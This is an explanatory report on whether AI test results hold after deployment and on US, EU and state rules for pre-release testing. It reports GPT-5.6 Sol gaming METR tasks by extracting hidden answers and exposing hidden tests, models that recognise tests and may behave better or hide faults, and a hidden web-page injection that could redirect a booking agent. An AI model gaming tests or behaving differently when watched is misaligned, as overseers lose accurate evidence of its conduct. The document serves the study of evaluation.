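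## Do AI test results hold after deployment?

The evaluators who disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra were all describing how it behaved in tests, but its users need to know how it will behave when they use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review, guided by more than 100 experts, of the evidence on advanced AI, calls the difference between performance in tests before deployment and performance in the real world the *evaluation gap*. It traces the gap to three limitations. Many tests do not measure the ability their designers claim to measure, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and nobody can anticipate every way a system might fail.

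### The SWE-bench audit

SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented example of a test that measured the wrong thing. For about 18 months, developers used it to compare how well their models write software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a fault that programmers had already repaired in an open-source project. The model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own repair. It passes if its code passes automatic tests that it isn't shown. Software engineers picked the problems from 1,699 candidates, with three engineers reviewing each one, so the set should have contained few flawed problems.

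OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious defects in 82 (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and rejected repairs that worked. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", which does not appear in the problem description. In another 26, the tests were too wide. In one case, programmers had repaired three faults in a mathematics library at once, and the tests checked all three, although the description covered only one.

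OpenAI audited problems that a model kept failing, where bad tests are probably most common, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole set. Still, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, were defective. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent, and the best model had already reached 80.9 percent.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For at least some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description.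 OpenAI competes with the other two companies, but its own model showed the same signs of exposure.

Flawed tests lower a model's score and exposure to the answers raises it, but the two errors don't cancel out. A model that has memorized the original repair can also supply the function name that a narrow test requires, so flawed tests give it a further advantage. A company choosing between two models by their scores might pick the one that had seen more of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken.

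### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when the tasks are sound, the result can depend on the scoring rule. METR summarises a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same standard set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

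METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. In an invented example, a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent if the evaluators discard those five tasks, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

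The rule also affects how the model compares with its rivals. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus.

The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the claim being tested. For a manager who wants working software, cheating is a failure, because a stolen answer is useless. But someone worried about cyberattacks should be more interested in a model that can break into a grading program than in one that can't. Counting the break-in as a failure may also understate what the model could do without cheating, because the test didn't include a legitimate attempt.

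METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI abilities. This is a reasonable way to decide when a test fails, although it relies partly on the developer's own data. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

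### Good scores and bad answers

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. But they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. This is probably because benchmark questions rarely come from someone who is upset or already believes the wrong answer, so a learned tendency to agree with people has little effect on the score.

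In one medical study, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies across more than 300,000 real interactions. Without the rate of such replies, the study doesn't show how large the gap was between benchmark results and performance in use.

Tests also miss failures that nobody has thought to look for. Researchers got round a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense, for example by asking how people used to make a weapon. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewordings can have a huge effect. Evaluators can add each trick to their tests once they know about it, but by then someone has usually discovered it in a released model.

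### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results are a poor guide to its behaviour after deployment, even if the tasks and scoring are perfect.

Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 5 percent of cases when it treats the situation as real, and in 0.5 percent when it recognises a test. It recognises 80 percent of tests and never mistakes real use for a test. Evaluators will then measure a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 percent, while the rate in real use is 5 percent. If the next version differs only in recognising 95 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.7 percent. The developer might report that violations had halved, although the rate in real use would still be 5 percent.

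*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by counting how often the model mentions the test unprompted. Using this kind of measure, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run. Anthropic reported a rise from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from different tests, so they can't show which company's model was more aware. They are also lower limits, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

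Researchers can also show a model a record of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every record, and its score for the record was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUC, where 0.5 would mean guessing, ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three main companies, the newest model scored highest, though Haiku is a smaller kind of model than Opus, so the comparison between those two reflects size as well as date.

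The models may have succeeded partly by recognising types of task. In the collection, 44 percent of the real interactions but only 24 percent of the tests involved agents. Labelling every agent session as real and every chat as a test would therefore give an AUC of about 0.60. The models did much better than that, but a collection with the same mix of tasks in its tests and real interactions would be a stricter test of awareness.

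The results also depend on the questions. Li and colleagues chose the most effective questions for each model, because a fixed set lowered the measured AUC by up to 0.08. Using conversations written by different models also distorted the results. All the models rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores, enough to change which models seemed most aware.

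A model that can identify a test when asked may never otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Even if it does, it may not act on the answer. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that detecting a test, representing it internally and changing behaviour because of it can be partly independent of each other. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave better because it is in a test, or worse because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. In tests of ability, it may deliberately underperform or exploit the test to score higher.

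Evaluators therefore can't correct a result by a standard amount. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one advanced model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment, but was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. METR would be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible faults, because it might have learned to hide them.

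### Three ways to make the results more reliable

One response is to make tests more realistic by removing clues such as fake company names, empty mailboxes and suspiciously convenient temptations. The UK AISI case study suggests that evaluators needn't remove every clue, because some come from the task itself. For example, a chatbot asked to solve a textbook puzzle may suspect a test even when a real student is asking. If the test contains the same mixture of tasks as real use, this kind of suspicion affects both equally, and the results remain a reasonable guide to behaviour after deployment. Clues from an artificial environment can make the results misleading, because they don't occur in real use.

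This argument works best for everyday behaviour. An evaluator testing whether a model would sabotage its developer has no large set of real cases to copy, and an invented case may contain clues that it is a test which the evaluator doesn't notice. Newer models' higher scores in *EvalDetectBench* suggest that tests will need to keep improving to stay as convincing as they are now.

Developers can also build tests from real usage, as Williams and colleagues did when they had a new model write the next reply in old conversations. This preserves the users' own requests, including their spelling mistakes, but the earlier replies still come from another model. When Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of a conversation with new ones, the original model's identity still affected the scores about as much as before. They recommend starting from conversations with models from the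 same family as the one being tested. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask once a model can do something new. Tests of agents also need tools that respond realistically. Such differences between the test and real use probably caused most of Williams and colleagues' worst error.

A third option is to look for awareness inside the model. Heidari and colleagues studied six openly available models. They compared each model's internal activity when a prompt said it was talking to a real user with its activity when the prompt said it was talking to an AI evaluator. From 16 such pairs, they calculated a direction in the activity that separated the two. The same direction also separated real conversations from benchmark questions, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. (Choosing the best of many layers makes this look slightly better than it is.)

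The internal signal was only weakly related to the models' replies. At least 94 percent of each model's replies showed no sign of test awareness, and the prompt-by-prompt correlation between the signal and the replies never exceeded 0.19. Evaluators who rely on a model's replies could therefore miss something it represents internally. But the signal may also reflect other differences between the two kinds of prompt, such as style or subject, so a strong signal doesn't prove that a model has identified a prompt as a test.

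A more useful experiment is to change the signal and observe how the model's behaviour changes. When Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's activity towards the "evaluator" side, the model mentioned tests more often. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering similar signals changed how models behaved on safety tests. Evaluators could use this technique to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and check whether it still behaves well. They would need access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders rarely get. Strong interventions can also damage the model. One model in Heidari and colleagues' study returned empty replies at some settings.

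### Eight assumptions behind a test result

Evaluation awareness is one reason why results may not carry over to real use. AI agents create others, even if they never recognise a test. Richard and colleagues examined 240 military testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, which they sort into four groups:

| Group | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide the system's possible behaviour into classes and test examples of each |
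| | They can specify its inputs in advance |
| | The tools and services it connects to are known before deployment |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same process |
| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system |
| | The system's objective stays fixed |
| Composability | Each part behaves in the whole system much as it did alone |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system well enough, and has the time and authority, to stop it |

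Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to book outpatient appointments. Staff test it on 300 referral letters and it makes no mistakes, so by the rule of three they conclude that it will get fewer than 1 percent of bookings wrong.

The staff chose the test letters, but in use the agent chooses some of its own inputs. For example, it might look up a clinic's opening hours on a web page where someone has hidden an instruction to cancel earlier bookings. Language models can mistake text they retrieve for instructions from their users, and none of the 300 letters tested whether the agent would make this mistake.

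The agent also keeps notes from one day to the next. After three months, it has written in its notes that patients from one district often miss appointments, and it starts to double-book them. Nobody repeats the test because the software hasn't been updated, but the agent no longer behaves as it did when it passed.

Then the hospital adds a second agent to arrange transport. Both agents work correctly alone, but the transport agent reads the appointment time as the pick-up time, and patients arrive late. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models got unsafe results 43 percent of the time, although each model alone complied with less than 3 percent of the attacker's requests. The experiment shows that models that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, but the 43 percent rate doesn't apply to ordinary teams of agents, because the attacker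 was deliberately exploiting the combination.

Even if the hospital has a clerk approve every booking, the clerk may miss these errors. With 60 bookings in an eight-hour day, the clerk has eight minutes for each. If the agents propose 600, that falls to 48 seconds. A high approval rate could mean that the agents are reliable or that checking has become a formality, so Richard and colleagues suggest recording when people reject a recommendation, and why.

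Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from the properties of agents and descriptions of testing methods, and did not run experiments to measure how much each one matters. Their evidence comes mainly from public US, British and NATO documents, so some armed forces may already have better methods that they don't publish. The assumptions are most useful as a checklist. An agent with no memory and no web access, for example, would avoid two of the hospital's problems.

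### Narrower claims that tests can support

Richard and colleagues think that current evidence can't support a broad claim such as "the booking agent is safe". They propose ten narrower claims that testers might support if the methods mature. Three concern what the agent is allowed to do. The hospital could claim that the agent is reliable for routine appointments at three named clinics, and test it thoroughly there. It could claim that its testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps, such as opening a patient's psychiatric records to find a phone number, even when the final booking looks right. It could also claim that a separate program blocks any cancellation that breaks fixed rules.

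The last of these is probably the easiest to defend, because it depends less on predicting what the agent will do. Engineers can inspect the rule and the program that enforces it, as they can with the interlock that keeps a generator from feeding the grid. But this only works for precise rules, such as "never cancel a cancer appointment without a doctor's approval", and not for vague ones like "treat patients well".

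Another three claims deal with change: that testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from normal variation, find its cause, and correct it in time. To support the first, the hospital could give the agent the same letter 50 times from the same starting point and record how much its actions vary. If it normally takes between four and nine steps, a run of 25 steps deserves attention. (The hospital would have to keep checking after release.)

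The remaining four claims concern groups of agents. Testers would need to show that the group performs as expected from its individual agents, and that they can observe the messages between agents, trace errors to their source, and detect behaviour that no single agent shows. These claims are harder to support. Richard and colleagues report that for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the claimed effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs. They propose no claims about supervision, because these would require studies of human operators as well as a stable measure of the system's performance.

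Checking an agent's steps also takes a lot of work, so evaluators often have another AI model judge them. In one comparison of such judges, none performed well on every type of task. In another experiment, researchers changed only an agent's written reasoning, not its actions, and raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90 percent. The hospital would therefore need to test the judge before relying on it.

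### When an imperfect test still helps

Some test results do hold up. For example, the results of Epic's internal tests of its revised sepsis model held up at four health systems. This was a favourable case, because the model did one narrow task and each health system had adjusted it beforehand.

For general-purpose models, the evidence that one test can predict another is better than the evidence that tests predict behavior in use. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create certain serious risks, including the automation of AI research. METR later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found a low-risk improvement in line with the trend. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes. This result supports METR's forecast but doesn't show how the model behaved for its users.

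A defective test can also be useful for a while. When the best models could solve only a third of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, 82 bad problems would have had little effect on a comparison between a weak model and a much stronger one. They mattered once the leading models scored within a few points of each other and close to the maximum.

A test can lose a lot of accuracy and still be worth running. For the company deciding whether to deploy a system with an 8 percent chance of failure, a test that caught 80 percent of bad systems was worth $5.48 million. If half of the bad systems it would have caught now recognise the test and behave well, it catches only 40 percent but is still worth $2.28 million. The test has value as long as it catches more than about 12 percent.

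This assumes that the company knows how good the test is, or at least makes the right decision. Suppose a failure would cost $300 million instead of $100 million. Without a test, the company would shelve the system and lose nothing. If it believes that the test catches 80 percent of bad systems, it will deploy any system that passes and expect to gain $3.48 million on average. If the test actually catches 40 percent, the company will lose $6.12 million on average, which is worse than having no test.

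A bad result is often easier to act on than a good one. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. As with Astra's Critical rating, the tests only had to show that the danger was plausible enough to justify the safeguards. If a later model passes the same tests, its developer needs much stronger evidence to justify removing the safeguards, including some reason to think that the model did not pass by recognising the tests.

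## What must be shown before deployment, and what can wait until after it?

An imperfect test can support a decision to deploy an AI system, but somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough and which questions can wait until people are using the system. Laws and official policies settle part of this. To compare them, it helps to ask who does the testing, what standard the results must meet, and who can refuse deployment if they fall short.

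| Deployment | Who tests | Standard | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major US weapon | The armed forces, with the intended users | Effective and suitable for combat | Pentagon leaders |
| High-impact AI in a US civilian agency | The agency | Expected results in real use | The agency |
| High-risk AI system in the EU | Usually the developer | Measures and thresholds chosen beforehand | The developer before sale, regulators afterwards |
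| Most powerful general-purpose models in the EU | The developer | State-of-the-art evaluation methods | The developer before release, the European Commission afterwards |
| Advanced AI model under US federal policy | The developer, and the government if the developer agrees | The developer's own policy, plus a classified cybersecurity benchmark | The developer |

### Weapons

For decades, US law has barred a major weapon from going beyond *low-rate initial production*, a limited first run, until the armed forces have finished an operational test. A computer simulation or design review does not count as an operational test. The manufacturer's staff can take part only in jobs they would also do in combat. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation must approve the test plan. After the test, the director reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the test was adequate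 and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

The director can't veto production, so the Pentagon can still buy a weapon that did badly in testing, although Congress will know. The limited first run can also become very large. By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, the manufacturer had delivered roughly 1,000.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run the tests themselves, so the cut need not reduce the number of tests, but it leaves fewer people outside the services to check whether the plans are adequate and the conclusions sound.

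The production rule also fits AI badly. Copying software costs almost nothing, so there is no production line to hold back. The Pentagon buys much of its AI through a separate route for software, and US law does not normally treat programmes on that route as major weapons programmes. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an invented AI programme and an invented conventional one through the planning stage of this route. They found that the rules worked reasonably well for frequent releases and cybersecurity, but gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing which version of a model is in use, deciding when to retrain it, and handling a decline in its performance. Other Pentagon documents fill some of these gaps, but each programme office has to find and interpret them itself.

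Lugo and Davis examined documents rather than programmes, so a good office may do better than the rules require. But a conscientious manager could follow the main instruction without ever planning a second test after retraining. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders. Richard and colleagues quote the department's promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". That promise will be hard to check unless someone specifies what the agents must achieve.

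### Civilian agencies and the European Union

US civilian agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) explains that before deploying such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefit, risks and data. Someone in the agency who is independent of the project must review the assessment. The agency must also monitor the system once it is in use.

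An agency's chief AI officer can issue a written waiver of a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can also exempt small, temporary pilots. These exceptions are sensible, since an agency may need to try a system on a few cases to find out how it performs. But the agency that wants the system also tests it, reviews the results and grants the waivers, so much depends on how willing its staff are to say no to colleagues who want to use it.

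A buyer cannot meet a duty to test if it has signed away the right to test. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly bought an AI product under a licence forbidding any "test or review" of it. Although the school had experts in AI governance and a standing AI committee, it got the clause removed only in last-minute negotiations. For a federal agency, accepting such a clause for a high-impact system would conflict with the budget office's rules.

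In the European Union, the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to test it before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The developer chooses the thresholds and, for most high-risk uses, certifies its own compliance. Outside bodies check some biometric systems and some products that already needed independent certification. Regulators can order a system off the market once it is on sale.

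Developers now have more time to comply. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

Separate duties began to apply in August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce any serious risks they find, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can run its own evaluations and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the developer does not need its approval to release one.

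### The voluntary US scheme for advanced models

The US government tests advanced models only with the developer's consent. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards.

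President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second scheme on 2 June. It directs agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

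A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days include about 21 working days. The voluntary AEF-1 standard suggests 20 working days for an independent evaluation, and SecureBio got four with GPT-6 Astra. Thirty days is adequate if the government gets the full period and has enough skilled testers.

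The scheme covers only cyberattacks. A benchmark of hacking ability would not have detected the dishonest reports that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and it doesn't measure help with biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also reports that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer that treats the review as optional may therefore still face a compulsory order, without knowing what standard the government will apply.

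In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the NSA director has the final say on both the standard and which models meet it, and argues that no outsider can catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, for example, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and the government would never ask for early access to it. Hubble's flawed mirror similarly passed its tests because the engineers trusted a single instrument that nobody had checked independently.

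There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. SWE-bench Verified became unreliable partly because its answers were public, and a published set of attacks could also help criminals. But the benchmark can be kept secret without having the same official assess the models and make the final decision. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models in secure facilities while government agencies still make the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but many depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore find it easier to resist pressure from a developer than from the government.

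The US government finished its framework for testing AI models in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026) but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Only the participating companies know the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, so outsiders can't tell how a model's test result affects its release.

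CAISI has also become less open. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that it had been directed to stop publishing its findings. An Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, says that by November the centre had a new name, no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this arrangement will let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

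On 29 September six AI companies signed a White House accord, promising internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. The accord is voluntary and one page long (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Several bills in Congress would have required testing or audits, but none had become law by late November (Tam, *United States*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting one of them, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits of AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

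### State audit laws

States have gone further than Congress. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent compliance audits from 2028. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California already requires similar frameworks and allows 15 days for incident reports.

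A compliance audit differs from a test. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that the state's governor signed in September, which set criteria for independent verifiers and create a register of auditors by 2029. The laws define an audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Suppose a developer has promised to test every model for cyber ability before release. An auditor can usefully discover that the developer skipped a model, but may not discover that the test was too easy.

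On 18 November, California's governor published recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Of the American rules and proposals for advanced models described here, this one would give an outside authority the clearest power to stop a model, but it is not yet law.

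### Which questions can wait?

The rules mostly leave open how much a developer must know before deployment. A question can reasonably wait until after deployment if people will notice a failure soon, can stop the system, and can repair the damage. When the hospital's booking agent puts a routine appointment on the wrong day, the patient complains and a clerk rebooks it. The hospital can therefore start using the agent with only a rough estimate of how often this happens.

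If the agent cancels a cancer patient's appointment and no one is told, the hospital may not find out for months, and the delay could be fatal. Before deployment, the hospital needs to show that a separate program blocks such cancellations. It must also show that staff can switch the agent off, recover the list of changes it made, and go back to booking by hand. These abilities justify leaving other questions open until after deployment, so the hospital has to test them rather than assume they work.

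### Silent trials and pilots

In a *silent trial*, the new system runs beside current practice, but nobody acts on its output. Suppose the booking agent reads the same 1,200 referral letters as the clerks over a month, records what it would have done, and agrees with them on 1,140. Reviewers find that the agent was wrong in 24 of the other 60 and the clerks in 36. If the agent and the clerks never made the same mistake, the agent's error rate is 2 percent and the clerks' is 3 percent. The reviewers should also check a sample of the 1,140, because both could have misread the same ambiguous letter.

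A silent trial also avoids a weakness of the 2026 study of Epic's revised sepsis model, because alerts that doctors never see can't affect the records used to judge the model. But a silent trial can't show whether doctors would respond to an alert. It also works less well for an agent than for a model that makes a single prediction. If the booking agent has to phone a patient before choosing a date, the silent trial has to stop at the phone call, because nobody knows what the patient would have said.

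A *pilot* answers these questions by letting the system affect a small number of real cases. The usual objection is that organisations run pilots in easy places. Suppose a health service has 20 clinics of equal size, and the agent gets 1 percent of bookings wrong at the five with the tidiest records and 4 percent at the rest. If those five volunteer, the pilot will show an error rate of 1 percent, but the rate across the service will be 3.25 percent. The service can instead choose clinics at random, or deliberately include some with messy records. If it also chooses at random which clinics get the agent first, it can compare them with the clinics still waiting.

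Choosing difficult sites strengthens another objection, that patients become test subjects. One answer is in the EU's AI Act, which lets developers test many high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, normally for no more than six months. Participants generally have to give informed consent and can withdraw, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions would suit a booking agent, but they can't protect a pedestrian who meets a self-driving car, because the pedestrian hasn't agreed to anything and nobody can reverse a collision.

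Supporters of pilots can fairly reply that current practice also harms people. If the clerks make more mistakes than the agent, not using the agent leads to more missed appointments. That argument needs evidence that the new system is probably better, and a silent trial is a good way to get it. A developer who has skipped the silent trial has much less basis for making the argument.

### Releasing in stages

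After a pilot, a developer can enlarge the group of users step by step, as OpenAI did when it reserved GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities for a small group. The rule of three shows how the size of the steps affects the risk. If *n* uses pass without a serious failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A next stage ten times as large could therefore produce

(3/*n*) × 10*n* = 30

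serious failures on average, even though the first stage had none. The answer is the same whether *n* is a thousand or a million, because it depends only on how much bigger the next stage is. If the developer merely doubles the number of uses, the limit is six failures. Going from 1,000 uses to about a million takes three tenfold steps or ten doublings, so the safer route is much slower.

A developer who stops at the first serious failure will usually see far fewer than 30. But this works only if the developer learns of failures quickly. The calculation also assumes that later users resemble earlier ones, but people who sign up early tend to be more skilled and forgiving than the public, and criminals may wait until access is easy.

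Once developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, they can't reverse the release. Anyone can then copy the model, run it on their own computers and train it further to remove its safeguards. An order to withdraw it would stop new downloads from the developer but wouldn't delete existing copies. Being able to withdraw a technology is one of the main reasons for leaving questions until after deployment, and it doesn't apply to these models.

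The developer can still release the model more safely by first offering it through its own servers and publishing the weights only after months of use have gone well. This delays the benefits of open models, such as letting outside researchers study them closely. Those months also won't reveal the most worrying kind of misuse, because customers can't freely retrain a model on the developer's servers. Before publishing the weights, the developer should have evaluators try to remove the safeguards, and should judge the release by what the model can do without them.

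### What only use can reveal

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a CAISI report, explain that even good tests before release can miss how a system changes the work around it. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds, which for the booking agent would mean checking:

- whether it still books appointments correctly;
- whether the service stays available and runs consistently;
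- whether clerks and patients can understand its decisions and find them good enough;
- whether anyone is attacking or misusing it;
- whether it follows the law and the hospital's rules;
- whether it has wider effects, such as making care harder to reach for some groups of patients.

A laboratory test could provide some evidence about the first of these, but very little about the last. Clerks might also stop reading letters carefully once they trust the agent, and then miss mistakes they used to catch. That would happen only after weeks of real use.

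The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops that included about 200 outside experts. It is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how well monitoring works. Practitioners had trouble detecting gradual changes in performance, keeping records across systems that run on many computers, and recognising deceptive behaviour. Companies also share too little information about incidents. How often to check, and how much of the checking people should do themselves, remain open questions.

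Monitoring can be slow even when it works. Suppose the agent makes 60 bookings a day, and staff check six of them at random. If its error rate rises from 1 to 3 percent, the staff will find about nine errors instead of three in 50 days. That is enough to make them suspicious, but by then the agent will have made about 90 mistakes. Checking every booking would reveal the change sooner but would take ten times as much work. It is therefore better to check every booking in which a mistake would be dangerous and only a sample of the rest.

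### Stop rules

A *stop rule* sets in advance which result will end or suspend a deployment. Suppose the hospital will accept an error rate of 1 percent but not 4 percent, and plans a pilot of 500 bookings. If it stops the pilot at the 11th error, it has about a 1 percent chance of stopping an agent whose true error rate is 1 percent, and about a 99 percent chance of stopping one whose rate is 4 percent. It would typically stop the 4 percent agent after around 275 bookings. Stopping at the fifth error would protect patients sooner, but it would end the pilot of an agent with a 1 percent error rate more than half the time.

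That rule suits ordinary mistakes. For a dangerous one, such as cancelling a cancer appointment, the hospital should stop at the first case and investigate.

Stop rules are weak because people may not use them. Silicon Valley Bank's managers responded to failed stress tests by changing the assumptions, and OpenAI had warnings about its models' behaviour weeks before the breach at Hugging Face. By the time a limit is reached, an organisation has usually spent money, made promises and found reasons to think that this failure doesn't count.

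Writing the rule down before the pilot makes such reasoning easier to recognise. The hospital can also give the decision to someone who didn't choose the agent, such as its head of patient safety, or have software suspend the agent at the limit. A counting mistake can trigger an automatic stop, but for a booking agent this would mean only a few hours of manual work. An automatic stop would be a bad idea for a system that patients can't do without for a few hours, like the generator.

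### Evidence with an expiry date

An expiry date deals with the same weakness by making the system stop unless someone decides to renew its approval. Under an ordinary stop rule, the system keeps running until someone decides to end it. Richard and colleagues, who treat deploying an AI agent as a decision that people have to keep making, recommend setting such conditions for agents and naming the person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

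The hospital's approval could expire after three months, or earlier if the supplier changes the model, someone connects the agent to a new tool, or another clinic starts using the agent. The hospital would then repeat the test on the original 300 letters, add some recent ones, and compare the results with those of the first test. Its contract must also require the supplier to announce changes to the model, so that the hospital knows when to retest.

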